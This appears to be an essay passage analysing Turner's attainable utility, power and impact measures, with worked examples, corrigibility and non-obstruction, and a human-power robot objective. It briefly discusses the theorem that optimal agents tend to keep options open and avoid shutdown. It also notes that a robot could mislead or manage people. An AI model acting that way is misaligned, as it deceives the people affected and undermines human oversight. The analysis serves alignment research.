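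For the same reason, attainable utilities for different goals do not add up. In state 1, the goal of being in state 2 has an optimal value of 1, and so does the goal of being in state 3. A goal that rewards both states equally also has an optimal value of 1, because the agent cannot be in both states at once. Turner credits Jacob Stavrianos with the general result that the optimal value of a combined goal is never more than the sum of the optimal values of its parts. This makes it harder to argue that a move to an equally good city feels like a big deal because the woman feels the change in each of her goals separately. Those separate changes may not add up to the change in her overall prospects, since each is calculated as if that goal were her only one.

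### Power as an average over goals

Attainable utility is the ability to achieve one goal, so its average over many goals measures how much an agent can do in general. Turner and colleagues use this average to define power, following a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. On this view, money is power because it helps with many different goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power.

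The plain average of optimal values has two faults as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer do anything about. It also grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, because the agent then collects rewards over an ever longer future. The definition corrects for both:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

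The average uses a probability distribution over reward functions $R$. The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

To apply this to the three states, suppose that the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and each reward independent of the others. An agent in state 2 is stuck there, so it will get that state's reward on every later step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the power of state 2 is 1/2. An agent in state 1 can choose whichever of states 2 and 3 has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the power of state 1 is 2/3.

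This makes Turner's notion of objective impact, which is impact on agents with almost any goal, somewhat more precise. An event that makes things worse for nearly every goal reduces power, but a fall in power need not be a loss for most goals. When the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, power falls from 2/3 to 1/2, yet half the goals prefer state 2 to state 3 and lose nothing. The other half lose 1/3 on average, so the mean loss over all goals is 1/6. Because power is an average, it would fall by the same amount if every goal lost 1/6.

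Power also depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal considered is to be in a dead-end state, that state has the most power. Their main theorem doesn't rely on a single distribution over goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, whichever distribution one starts from and then shuffles among the states. The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly, and the dissertation extends it to many other ways of making decisions. But power is still defined using optimal value, so it measures what an agent could achieve from a state by choosing perfectly. An agent that chooses badly may achieve much less from the same state.

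### Attainable utility as one kind of expected utility

After the first posts in *Reframing Impact*, a reader asked Turner how attainable utility relates to expected utility, and guessed that the two should be close for an agent that expects to maximise. Turner replied that in reinforcement learning, attainable utility is one particular expected utility, the optimal value $V^*(s)$.

Expected utility is broader than attainable utility because one can calculate it for many things besides the best policy. One can calculate it for a single act, but the result depends on what the agent does later. Drafting a reply tonight leads to an outcome worth 10 if Maya later sends it and 4 if she does not. One can also calculate it for any complete policy, including a bad one. The policy of putting the reply off until the offer lapses has an expected utility of 4.

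Finally, an agent can calculate an expected utility from its whole state of belief, including its beliefs about its own behaviour. Write $b$ for the agent's beliefs and $V^{\pi}(b)$ for the return it expects if it follows policy $\pi$. If the agent is unsure which policy it will follow, its expected utility is

$$EU(b) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid b)\, V^{\pi}(b),$$

while its attainable utility, in the sense of optimal value, is $V^*(b) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(b)$. The expected utility is an average of the same numbers from which the attainable utility takes the largest, so it can never be higher.

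The difference between attainable and expected utility, $V^*(b) - EU(b)$, is the shortfall the agent expects from acting less than perfectly. For the student who wants a book, the shortfall is zero if she is sure to make the best choice at every step. Suppose instead that she knows she will be too annoyed to order anything if the shop has sold out. Then she will get the book only if it is on the shelf, so her expected utility is 0.6. Her attainable utility is still 0.8, so the shortfall is 0.2.

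### Impact as a change in expected utility

When Turner asked his readers for a sentence that explains why things matter, one of them answered with a formula based on expected utility. On this definition, the impact of an event on an agent is the difference between the expected utility the agent has now and the expected utility it would have if it were certain that the event will happen. Another reader gave the same answer in words, that something is a big deal if it causes a large swing in expected utility. If $E$ is the event,

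$$\text{Impact}(E) = \mathbb{E}[u \mid E] - \mathbb{E}[u].$$

The reader took the absolute value of this difference, which gives the size of the impact but not its direction. Keeping the sign is better, because otherwise equally large good and bad news would get the same score.

The definition gives sensible results in Turner's example of the Sun. Let the utility be 100 if life goes on and 0 if the Sun explodes. People who have grown up 99% sure of an explosion have an expected utility of 1. When they learn that it will not happen, their expected utility rises by 99. For people who give the explosion a chance of one in a million, the same news adds only 0.0001. If the first group instead learn that the Sun will explode, they lose just 1, because their expected utility was already that low. Weighted by probability, their possible gain and loss balance exactly, as $0.01 \times 99 = 0.99 \times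 1$. The same is true of any agent with consistent beliefs, because if it expected the news to raise its expected utility on average, its present expected utility would be too low.

An event therefore has no impact when it happens if the agent was already certain of it. A disaster that everyone foresaw had its impact when they first came to expect it. The same is true of attainable utility if one calculates it from the agent's beliefs, as Turner does.

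### When the two definitions agree

The change in expected utility and the change in optimal value are equal for an agent that is certain to act optimally, both before it learns of the event and afterwards. The proof is short. Before the event, such an agent gives a probability above zero only to policies that are optimal by its beliefs $b$. Every one of these has the value $V^*(b)$, so their average is also $V^*(b)$, and therefore $EU(b) = V^*(b)$. After the event the agent has new beliefs $b'$. It may have to change its plans, but it is certain to change them in the best way, so $EU(b') = V^*(b')$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

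$$EU(b') - EU(b) = V^*(b') - V^*(b).$$

The agent does not need to know which of several equally good policies it will follow, and it can have any degree of uncertainty about the rest of the world. A student who always makes the best choice has an expected utility and an attainable utility of 0.8 as she walks to the shop. When she finds that the book has sold out, both fall to 0.5, so the impact is a loss of 0.3 on either definition.

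For the student who will be too annoyed to order, finding the shelf empty lowers expected utility from 0.6 to 0, but lowers attainable utility by only 0.3, as before. Her expected utility falls further because the empty shelf puts her in a situation she handles badly. Her shortfall grows from 0.2 to 0.5, which accounts for the whole difference between the two losses. In general, the change in expected utility is the change in attainable utility minus the change in the shortfall. Perfect behaviour therefore guarantees that the two definitions agree, but they also agree about any event that leaves an imperfect agent's shortfall unchanged.

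### Maya's offer in numbers

Maya's shortfall is much larger. The best policy available to her is to reply by Friday, so her optimal value is 10. She thinks there is a 30% chance that she will do this and a 70% chance that she will keep her current job, so her expected utility is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 4 = 5.8$. The shortfall of 4.2 comes from her habit of putting things off.

Now suppose the company withdraws the offer, which Maya had thought very unlikely. She is left with her current job, worth 4, whatever she does. Her optimal value has fallen by 6 and her expected utility by 1.8. The second loss is only 30% of the first because she would probably have missed the deadline anyway.

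Suppose instead that the offer stands and a friend promises to phone Maya on Friday morning to remind her to reply. She had not expected a reminder, and she now thinks there is a 90% chance that she will reply. Her expected utility becomes $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$, which is 3.6 more than before. Her optimal value is still 10, because she could have replied without the reminder.

| Maya's situation | Optimal value | Change | Expected utility | Change |
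|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offer stands | 10 | – | 5.8 | – |
| The company withdraws the offer | 4 | −6 | 4 | −1.8 |
| A friend promises to remind her | 10 | 0 | 9.4 | +3.6 |

The two measures differ on the size of the changes and also rank them in opposite orders. By expected utility, the reminder matters twice as much to Maya as losing the offer would. By optimal value, losing the offer would be a serious setback and the reminder does not matter at all. These comparisons do not depend on the scale Maya uses for her utilities, so doubling every number or adding 50 to each would leave them unchanged.

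The calculation shows that the phrase "how well an agent can achieve its goal" is ambiguous when the agent does not expect to act perfectly. Maya can get the new job in the sense that nothing prevents her, but she cannot count on getting it. The calculation does not show whether attainable utility or expected utility better measures impact.

### What "attainable" leaves in

The word "attainable" can also mislead by suggesting something the agent gets by its own efforts. The optimal value can include reward the agent would receive whatever it did. In the three-state example, an agent in state 2 has no choices left, so the maximum is over a set with only one member, but with a reward of 3 per step its optimal value is still 6.

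Suppose a father is waiting while his daughter has an operation in another city. Success is worth 10 to him and failure 0, and the surgeon has told him that they are equally likely. Nothing he does can affect the result. His optimal value is 5 while he waits, and it will be 10 or 0 when the hospital calls with the result. By Turner's definition, the call has a positive or negative impact of 5, though it would be odd to say that he attained his daughter's recovery.

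In cases like this, the two definitions of impact agree however badly the agent behaves. The operation adds the same amount to the value of every policy the father might follow, so the news changes the value of his best policy and the average value of his likely policies equally, and his shortfall stays the same. The same is true of the Sun example, as long as nobody can do anything about it and the news does not change how well people run their lives.

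The quantity might fit its name better if it left out whatever would happen regardless of the agent's choices. The definition of power partly does this by subtracting the reward for the present state. A stricter version would subtract the value of doing nothing from the optimal value, leaving only what the agent's choices can add. But on that measure, the call from the hospital would have no impact on the father, and the torture on Iniron would have no impact on people who can't stop it. Turner's account is supposed to explain why news like this matters, so he needs the wider quantity. The stricter one might describe some people better. The reader who imagined feeling little at the news that the Sun would survive said this was because he could not have done anything about it.

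## What an agent could attain and what it expects to attain

Turner describes attainable utility in two ways, which give different numbers for anyone like Maya. The formula in *Towards a New Impact Measure* and the attainable utility landscape both assume optimal choice, and Turner describes people as considering and discarding possibilities until they find the best plan they can. But in the notes to a post on how people calculate attainable utility, he writes that "actual AU seems to be an on-policy prediction", and that a value based on what the agent could do would be closer to the optimal value. He adds that he does not know exactly what such a prediction means for an agent inside its environment.

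This is consistent with his use of $V^*(s)$ for attainable utility in reinforcement learning if he means the optimal value for the simple models and a prediction for people. But the term still has two readings. On the optimal reading, attainable utility is what an agent could get by making the best choices from now on, which is 10 for Maya. On the predictive reading, it is what an agent expects to get given what it believes it will do, which is 5.8 for Maya.

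### Ability without habit

Suppose a company gives a raise to any employee who asks for one, and one employee is so timid that he is certain he will never ask. If the company abolishes the raise, he expects to earn the same as before, so on the predictive reading the change has no impact on him. But he has lost the chance to get a raise if he later becomes willing to ask. The optimal reading counts this loss because it makes no assumptions about his character.

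The optimal reading also doesn't require an agent to predict its own behaviour. Maya can work out her optimal value from the deadline and the two jobs. To work out her expected utility, she must also predict what she will do, and the prediction may change what she does. If thinking about the 30% leads her to set an alarm, that figure is no longer accurate.

An agent's forecast of its own behavior can also keep it from trying. Suppose that replying took Maya two evenings, one to draft the letter and one to send it, that drafting lowered her utility by 1, and that without a draft she would certainly keep her current job. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she would send the draft, writing it changes her expected utility by $0.1 \times 6 - 1 = -0.4$, so she does not start. If the chance is 90%, writing it raises her expected utility by 4.4. Her low estimate may be wrong, but she will never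 find out, because she will never have a draft to send. An agent that assumes it will make good choices later avoids this problem. Turner thinks people plausibly use attainable utility to make decisions, and for that purpose it has to account for some things the agent may never do.

### Options that nobody takes

The predictive reading is better at explaining how people feel. A man who lives next to a gym would be healthier and happier by his own standards if he used it, but he hasn't been inside for ten years. When the gym closes, his optimal value falls, perhaps by as much as that of a member who went every day, but he doesn't mind because he stopped expecting to use it long ago. Maya's reminder is the opposite case. It gives her no new option, but she would still be glad of it. Even the timid employee may feel nothing when the raise disappears, or may feel relieved that he can stop thinking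 about it.

People also choose to give up options. They hand a friend their car keys before a party, install software that blocks websites, and put savings where they cannot touch them until retirement. If attainable utility is the most an agent could attain, losing an option can never increase it by itself, because the best of a smaller set is at most as good as the best of a larger one. But losing an option can increase the utility an agent expects to attain, if the agent would have chosen that option and regretted it. Giving up options is therefore hard to explain if people judge their prospects by assuming that they will always choose well.

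Turner wanted one quantity to capture both a person's ability to get what they want and the change they feel. The examples of the timid employee and the man next to the gym suggest that the two can differ. A person can lose an ability without feeling any loss, and in such a case the predictive reading of attainable utility measures the feeling rather than the ability.

### A safe and a proof

Maya knows what to do and can do it. Other people fail because they lack information or cannot work out what their information implies, and the optimal reading has to treat these cases differently.

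Suppose an heir inherits a safe whose contents are worth 10 to her. It has a four-digit code, which she does not know, and one wrong entry will lock it for good. She can physically press any four digits, including the right ones, so the best policy given all the facts is worth 10. But Turner calculates attainable utility from the agent's beliefs. By hers, each code has a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the best policy is worth 0.001. If $w$ stands for a way the world might be, the difference is between the two sides of

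$$\max_{\pi} \sum_w P(w)\, V^{\pi}_w \;\le\; \sum_w P(w)\, \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_w .$$

On the left, the heir picks one policy for all the worlds she cannot tell apart, and on the right, she picks after learning which world she is in. The difference, 9.999, is what she would gain by learning the code. The left side is the sensible measure of her prospects, and the predictive reading gives the same value as long as she does try a code.

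A proof that nobody has found is harder to deal with. Suppose a mathematician will get 10 if she proves a conjecture by the end of the year and nothing otherwise. A fifty-page proof exists that uses only axioms she already accepts, and she could type it in a day. Standard probability theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what an agent knows, so an ideal reasoner with her information would know which pages to type and would value the best policy at 10. The mathematician has no idea which pages to type, and thinks a year of work would give her a 5% chance of success, worth 0.5. The safe would resemble this case if its code were the prime factors of an enormous number engraved on the door. The heir would then have all the information she needed and still be unable to open it.

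The table compares these two women with Maya, assuming that the heir and the mathematician do their best.

| | Heir | Mathematician | Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, given every fact | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best policy, given her information and perfect reasoning | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| Best policy she can work out | 0.001 | 0.5 | 10 |
| What she expects to get | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

The value falls in a different row for each of them because the heir lacks information, the mathematician lacks computation and Maya lacks will. The first three rows are all versions of the optimal reading. Turner's 2018 formula gives the second if the agent models the world as an ideal reasoner would, as AIXI does with its unlimited computing power. That version does not suit people. If a beginner at chess loses her queen to another beginner, she is right to think that she has nearly lost, but her prospects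 in the second row barely change because a perfect player in her seat would probably still win.

For people, the most plausible optimal reading is the one in the third row. It takes the maximum over a limited set of policies $\Pi$:

$$V_{\Pi}(b) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi}(b).$$

Attainable utility is the optimal value if $\Pi$ contains every policy, and the on-policy value if $\Pi$ contains only the policy the agent will actually follow. These two readings are the extremes, and the dispute is about which policies to include. Turner's later post *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* includes only policies "cognitively accessible to the human", which would exclude a policy of typing out an undiscovered proof.

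The predictive reading gives a sensible number for all three women without any such set. But the number doesn't show how their difficulties differ, and someone who wants to help needs to know that the heir lacks a code and Maya lacks a phone call.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued about a case much like Maya's. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has plenty of time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and second best if he declined, so that someone else could write it. The worst outcome would be for him to accept and never write it, and that is what would happen if he accepted. Philosophers disagree about whether he ought to accept.

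Possibilists say that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could complete. Actualists say that he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do after accepting. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. The possibilist judges accepting by its optimal action value $Q^*$, which is 10, and the actualist by its on-policy action value $Q^{\pi}$, which is 0. If the professor instead had a probability $p$ of writing the review after accepting, the actualist would value accepting at $10p$ and prefer it to declining only if $p$ were above 40%.

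Actualism gives better practical advice. An editor who knows the professor would rather he declined, and so would the author of the book. But possibilists object that actualism lets people escape their duties by having vices, since a lazier professor has to agree to less. Actualism also implies that he ought to accept and write the review, because that is the best whole course of action, and yet that he ought not to accept. This seems odd, but an actualist can answer that the first verdict is about a plan and the second is about a single act. A compromise is to count as options only what the professor can ensure by deciding now. He ought then to accept if a firm decision today would get the review written, and to decline if no decision he makes today would last until the book arrives.

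Resolving this debate would not show which reading of attainable utility is right, because both sides agree that the professor could write the review and that he won't. They disagree only about what he should do. A possibilist can blame him for declining and still expect no review from him. But the worry about vices does apply to the predictive reading. On that reading, an unreliable person has less to lose, so taking an opportunity away from him has less impact on him. That would be a bad way to decide how much compensation he deserves, though it may describe his feelings fairly.

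### Planning around oneself

Decision theorists ask a related question about how to make plans that one may later abandon. Suppose a man can go to the dentist on any day from Monday to Friday. The visit causes him 4 units of discomfort that day and brings 6 units of comfort afterwards. He is impatient, so each day he gives everything after that day half its weight. Going today is then worth $-4 + 0.5 \times 6 = -1$, going tomorrow is worth $0.5 \times (-4 + 6) = 1$, and not going is worth 0, so on each day before Friday he prefers to go the next day.

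A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best and assumes that he will carry it out. On Monday he plans to go on Tuesday, on Tuesday he plans to go on Wednesday, and on Friday, with no days left, he stays at home. From Monday to Thursday he wrongly believes that his prospects are worth 1. A sophisticated chooser works backwards, predicting what he will do at each step. He sees that he will refuse on Friday. On Thursday, then, he is choosing between going that day, at −1, and never going, at 0, so he will refuse again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so on Monday he correctly expects 0.

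Neither man gets his tooth fixed, but the sophisticated one foresees this and can prevent it. If the dentist charges 2 for a missed appointment, he can book one for Tuesday. On Tuesday he will prefer going, at −1, to paying 2. On Monday, the arrangement is worth 1 to him. The naive man sees no need for it, because he already expects to go.

Sophisticated choice suggests a useful quantity between the two readings. The agent treats its present action as open and predicts only its later ones, which gives the value $\max_a Q^{\pi}(b,a)$. This is never lower than the on-policy value and never higher than the optimal value:

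$$V^{\pi}(b) \;\le\; \max_a Q^{\pi}(b,a) \;\le\; V^*(b).$$

Suppose Professor Procrastinate is too polite to decline a review, but has only a 20% chance of writing one he has accepted. His optimal value is 10, which he gets if he accepts and writes the review. His on-policy value is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. If he takes the best action now, given how he will behave later, he declines and gets 4. For making a decision, 4 is the right figure, because using it means assuming neither that he will reliably write the review nor that he has to accept it.

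This quantity does not help much with Maya. She can reply now in a single act, so her best present action is worth 10, the same as her optimal value. Sophisticated choice protects an agent only from its future lapses, and Maya is lapsing now. It also does not remove the risk that a pessimistic forecast will be self-fulfilling, as happened with the draft.

### Whether feasible means willing

Whether "reply by Friday" belongs among Maya's policies depends on whether it is feasible for her. Political philosophers have debated feasibility in connection with plans such as a basic income or open borders. Southwood's *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* describes several accounts. On some, an action is feasible if the agent is likely to do it, and on others, if the agent would be likely to succeed if it tried. Philosophers also disagree about whether an action can be feasible for someone who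 cannot bring himself to do it. A man with a phobia of spiders, for example, would succeed in picking one up if he tried, but he cannot make himself try.

Southwood does not think ordinary language can settle this, because people use "feasible" correctly in both ways. He suggests asking what the notion is for. One answer is that it limits what people ought to do, since nobody ought to do what is infeasible. If only likely actions were feasible, it would follow that people never ought to do what they are unlikely to do, which seems plainly false. But Southwood finds the answer itself unsatisfactory. Some philosophers reject this limit, for instance because a bad character can make it infeasible for someone to do what he ought to do. There is also even more disagreement about what people ought to do than about what is feasible.

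His own answer is that judgements of feasibility identify the actions worth deliberating about. He uses "deliberation" to mean weighing considerations to try to reach a decision, not just forming a belief about what one will do. This explains why, if it is infeasible for a group to eliminate poverty, it would be inappropriate for them to decide to eliminate it and just as inappropriate to decide not to. The limit on "ought" does not explain this.

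This test separates the cases in the table fairly well, though Southwood did not design it for attainable utility. Maya can sensibly deliberate about whether to reply, even if she thinks she probably won't. The heir can deliberate about whether to try 4071, but not about whether to enter the right code, whatever it is. The mathematician can deliberate about spending the year on the conjecture, but not about writing out the proof. The test therefore includes Maya's reply, which she lacks only the will to send, but excludes the right code and the proof because the heir and the mathematician don't know them. This gives the third row of the table. The man with the phobia is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether he has anything to decide.

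The optimal reading, limited to policies the agent can work out, suits someone making a decision better than someone receiving news. When Maya asks herself on Thursday night whether she will reply, she is no longer deciding what to do, and 30% may be an honest answer.

### Measures for imperfect people

Turner moved away from perfect choice when he considered how an AI system affects people's ability to pursue their goals. In 2020 he called an AI system non-obstructive if switching it on does not make a person worse at achieving any of a set of goals. His definition uses a function, $\text{pol}$, which takes a goal $P$ and returns the policy the person would follow if they had that goal. If $S$ is the set of goals and $\pi^{AI}$ is the system's policy, the condition is

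$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S.$$

Each side is the person's attainable utility for $P$, given how they would pursue it and what the system does. For example, suppose a person can choose between donuts and hot dogs if the system is off, and the system always produces pancakes if it is on. The system then obstructs anyone who prefers hot dogs to pancakes.

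The function $\text{pol}$ lets the measure depend on human skill, and Turner thinks an analysis that ignored people's cognitive abilities would be obviously flawed. He notes that if people were vastly more intelligent, even a superintelligent system devoted to making paperclips might hardly affect their prospects. It is less clear how the function treats weakness of will. Turner describes $\text{pol}(P)$ as the person's best plan for the goal, but the policy a procrastinator would follow differs from his best plan. The measure also covers what people would achieve with many goals they do not have, so it does not forecast what they will get.

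One reader argued that the definition gives bad results whether $\text{pol}$ overstates how well people pursue goals or describes it accurately. If it overstates this, a system can meet the condition while leaving people in a world where perfect choices succeed and any mistake is disastrous. If it is accurate, the condition can stop the system from correcting their mistakes. Suppose people cannot yet tell which of two goals they have, and are following a plan that is ideal for the second goal but only 40% as good for the first. The system could tell them about another plan that is 99% as good for the second goal and much better for the first. The condition forbids this, because they would do 1% worse if the second goal turned out to be theirs.

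Turner suggested allowing a small loss, for example by requiring the system to preserve 98% of the value for every goal, and the reader agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. Turner also replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want AI systems they can correct, not as a rule for a system to follow. This answers the objection as far as design is concerned, but the reader's point about realistic policies also applies to attainable utility. The reader imagined a person whose software has a hidden error that makes it pursue the opposite of his goal. Giving this person money makes him worse off by his own standards, although his optimal value goes up.

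Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the unspecified function with an explicit model of human choice. They propose that a robot should try to increase human power, roughly the number of goals a person can reliably reach. A goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about, and its value is the probability of reaching one of them. The robot does not need to know which goal the person has. It assumes that for each goal $g$ in state $s$ the person follows the policy

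$$\pi_h(s,g) = \nu\, \pi^0_h(s,g) + (1-\nu)\, \text{softmax}_{\beta}\big(Q^m_h(s,g,\cdot)\big).$$

With probability $\nu$, the person acts from habit, $\pi^0_h$. Otherwise they tend to choose actions they think will help, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the best one. Maya would fit this model if her habit were never to reply, $\nu$ were 0.7, and she always chose correctly when not acting from habit. The model represents limits on information with $Q^m_h$, the person's estimate of what each action will achieve, which may rest on false beliefs about other people.

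The estimate also assumes that the robot will do the worst thing its past commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham say that they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and not because it is realistic. They therefore calculate a second value, $V^e_h$, the probability that the person will actually reach the goal, given what the robot really does. Power adds up these probabilities over all goals:

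$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V^e_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. With $\zeta = 2$, a person choosing between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. If each option is instead a coin toss between two outcomes, the person can reach four outcomes with probability 1/2 each and has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

A menu of actions illustrates how far this departs from the optimal value. Suppose the robot can offer a person any number $k$ of actions, each of which achieves a different goal. A longer menu always helps someone who chooses perfectly, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes picks the right action with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, ignoring habit, and this probability falls as $k$ grows. Power is highest when $k$ is about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the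 best menu has about six actions.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits | Power of a perfect chooser in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 | 6.64 |

In all five training runs in a small simulated world, a robot trained on this measure learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person behind the door wanted to go. A robot that assumed that people choose perfectly would also have had reason to open the door, so the experiment does not test the model of human error. The menu example better illustrates what that model adds, but it is a calculation, not an observation of people.

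Measuring what people will achieve also gives a robot reasons to manage them. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to provide the means of self-harm only to someone it considers sufficiently rational. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would make it harder for them to reach their goals. They also warn that errors in training could give the robot a convenient but false picture of human behaviour. Small errors could have large effects. With $\zeta = 2$, a person with $\beta = 3$ does best with a menu of about nineteen items, but a robot that took $\beta$ to be 1 would offer only two.

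## Felt impact as prediction error

Turner's notes on how people calculate attainable utility also contain a claim about feeling: "Felt impact corresponds to TD error." The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between an earlier estimate of an agent's prospects and the estimate it makes one step later, counting any reward it receives in between. If the agent goes from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives the reward $r$ on the way, the error is

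$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $V$ is the agent's estimate of value. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought this idea into psychology in the early 1980s. It explains how an animal can learn to predict rewards without waiting to see how everything turns out. After each step, the animal raises its estimate for the earlier state if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative.

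On this account, people do not feel a fully expected event as impact. Suppose a worker is sure of her wages and does not discount the future. On payday she receives them, and the value of what is still to come falls by the same amount, so the error is zero. She may enjoy the money, but nothing has turned out better or worse than she expected. Similarly, when the agent in the three-state example walks to state 2 as planned, its optimal value rises from 3 to 6, but the TD error is $0 + 0.5 \times 6 - 3 = 0$.

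The prediction error occurs when the agent learns the news, so Maya feels the loss of her offer when she reads the company's email. The error is −1.8 if $V$ is her on-policy value function and −6 if it is her optimal value function.

### What the errors average to

The on-policy value of a state is by definition the average of $r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')$ over the actions the agent might take and what might happen next. If the agent estimates these values correctly, its TD errors average zero, so good and bad surprises balance. This is true even if the agent behaves badly, because its value estimates already take that behavior into account.

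With the optimal value, the average depends on what the agent does. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, points out that the average TD error after an action is the action's advantage, meaning the value of taking that action minus the value of the state. For the optimal value this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s, a] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) \le 0.$$

The average error is zero if the agent takes a best action and negative otherwise, so a positive error can come only from luck.

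We can also add up the errors over time. With no discounting, the first error is $r_0 + V(s_1) - V(s_0)$ and the second is $r_1 + V(s_2) - V(s_1)$. The two $V(s_1)$ terms cancel, and so does every later pair, which leaves the total reward minus the first estimate. Gershman uses this cancellation to show that an agent's expected future errors sum to $V^{\pi}(s) - \hat{V}(s)$, where $\hat{V}$ is its estimate. If the estimate is the optimal value, the sum is $V^{\pi}(s) - V^*(s)$, which is minus the shortfall. An agent that judges its prospects by the best it could do can therefore expect its disappointments to add up to what it loses by not doing its best.

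### Maya on Friday

Suppose that when Maya wakes up on Friday, she still gives herself a 30% chance of replying, and that we treat the day as a single step. By midnight she has either the new job, worth 10, or her current one, worth 4.

| Friday's outcome | Chance | Error under the on-policy value (5.8) | Error under the optimal value (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya replies | 30% | +4.2 | 0 |
| Maya misses the deadline | 70% | −1.8 | −6 |
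| Average | | 0 | −4.2 |

She would also feel the loss at different times under the two value functions. Suppose her chance of replying had instead been 30% on Monday, and fell to 20%, then 5%, then zero as the week went by without a reply. Her on-policy value would go from 5.8 to 5.2, 4.3 and 4, so she would feel the loss of 1.8 in three small steps. Her optimal value would stay at 10 as long as she could still reply, then drop by 6 all at once.

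The optimal version predicts that Maya will feel nothing if she sends her reply at eleven on Friday night, because she has only done what she could have done all along. Most people in her place would feel relieved or even proud, as the on-policy version predicts. The on-policy version also predicts that someone who always answers letters promptly would feel almost nothing on sending a reply. The optimal version may describe a perfectionist, who takes every success for granted and counts every lapse as a loss.

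Learning gives another reason to favour the on-policy value. Suppose Maya got a similar offer every year, started with an estimate of 10, and each time moved her estimate a tenth of the way towards what she actually got. Her errors would be negative on average until the estimate reached 5.8. After ten offers, her estimate would average about 7.3. If the feeling of impact is the signal that corrects people's estimates, experience should pull those estimates towards what people actually get. This argument is not conclusive, because other learning methods can estimate the optimal value from imperfect behaviour, but it fits Turner's remark in the same notes that attainable utility seems to be an on-policy prediction.

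### Dopamine neurons

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like a TD error comes from monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares the formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrain. In one task, a monkey got a little fruit juice if it touched a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light, even though nothing happened then.

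In the formula, unexpected juice gives a positive error, expected juice gives none, and missing juice gives a negative one. The burst at the light corresponds to news that the monkey responds to when it arrives. The drop after the monkey's own mistake does little to favour the optimal value over the on-policy value, because a well-trained monkey presumably makes few mistakes, so its on-policy value would be nearly as high.

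The neurons are a poor match for impact when it comes to threats, which a theory of impact has to cover as well as missing rewards. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not set off the bursts, and very few of the neurons responded to signs that something unpleasant was coming. The recordings also measure firing rates, so they don't show whether the missing juice felt like a big deal to the monkeys.

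### Happiness in a gambling game

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 26 people while they made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. Prizes went up to £3. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you right now?" Their money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their average happiness rating went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

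The ratings did rise and fall in between, and Rutledge and colleagues modelled them as

$$H_t = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \gamma^{\,t-j}\left( w_1\, CR_j + w_2\, EV_j + w_3\, RPE_j \right).$$

Here $CR_j$ is the certain amount, if the participant took it on trial $j$. If the participant gambled instead, $EV_j$ is the gamble's expected value and $RPE_j$ is the reward prediction error, the prize minus that expected value. The factor $\gamma$ now sets how quickly the effect of past trials fades. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound just won. All three weights were positive, and the prediction error had a larger weight than the expected value. The model explained about 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. The same pattern held in two further laboratory experiments and among 18,420 unpaid users of a smartphone game.

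The difference between the last two weights is what makes expectations count against a prize. Since the prize $R$ is the expected value plus the prediction error,

$$w_2\, EV + w_3\, RPE = w_3\, R - (w_3 - w_2)\, EV.$$

If $w_3$ is the larger weight, winning £2 from a poor gamble makes people happier than winning £2 from a good one. If the two weights were equal, the expected value would cancel out and only the prize would matter.

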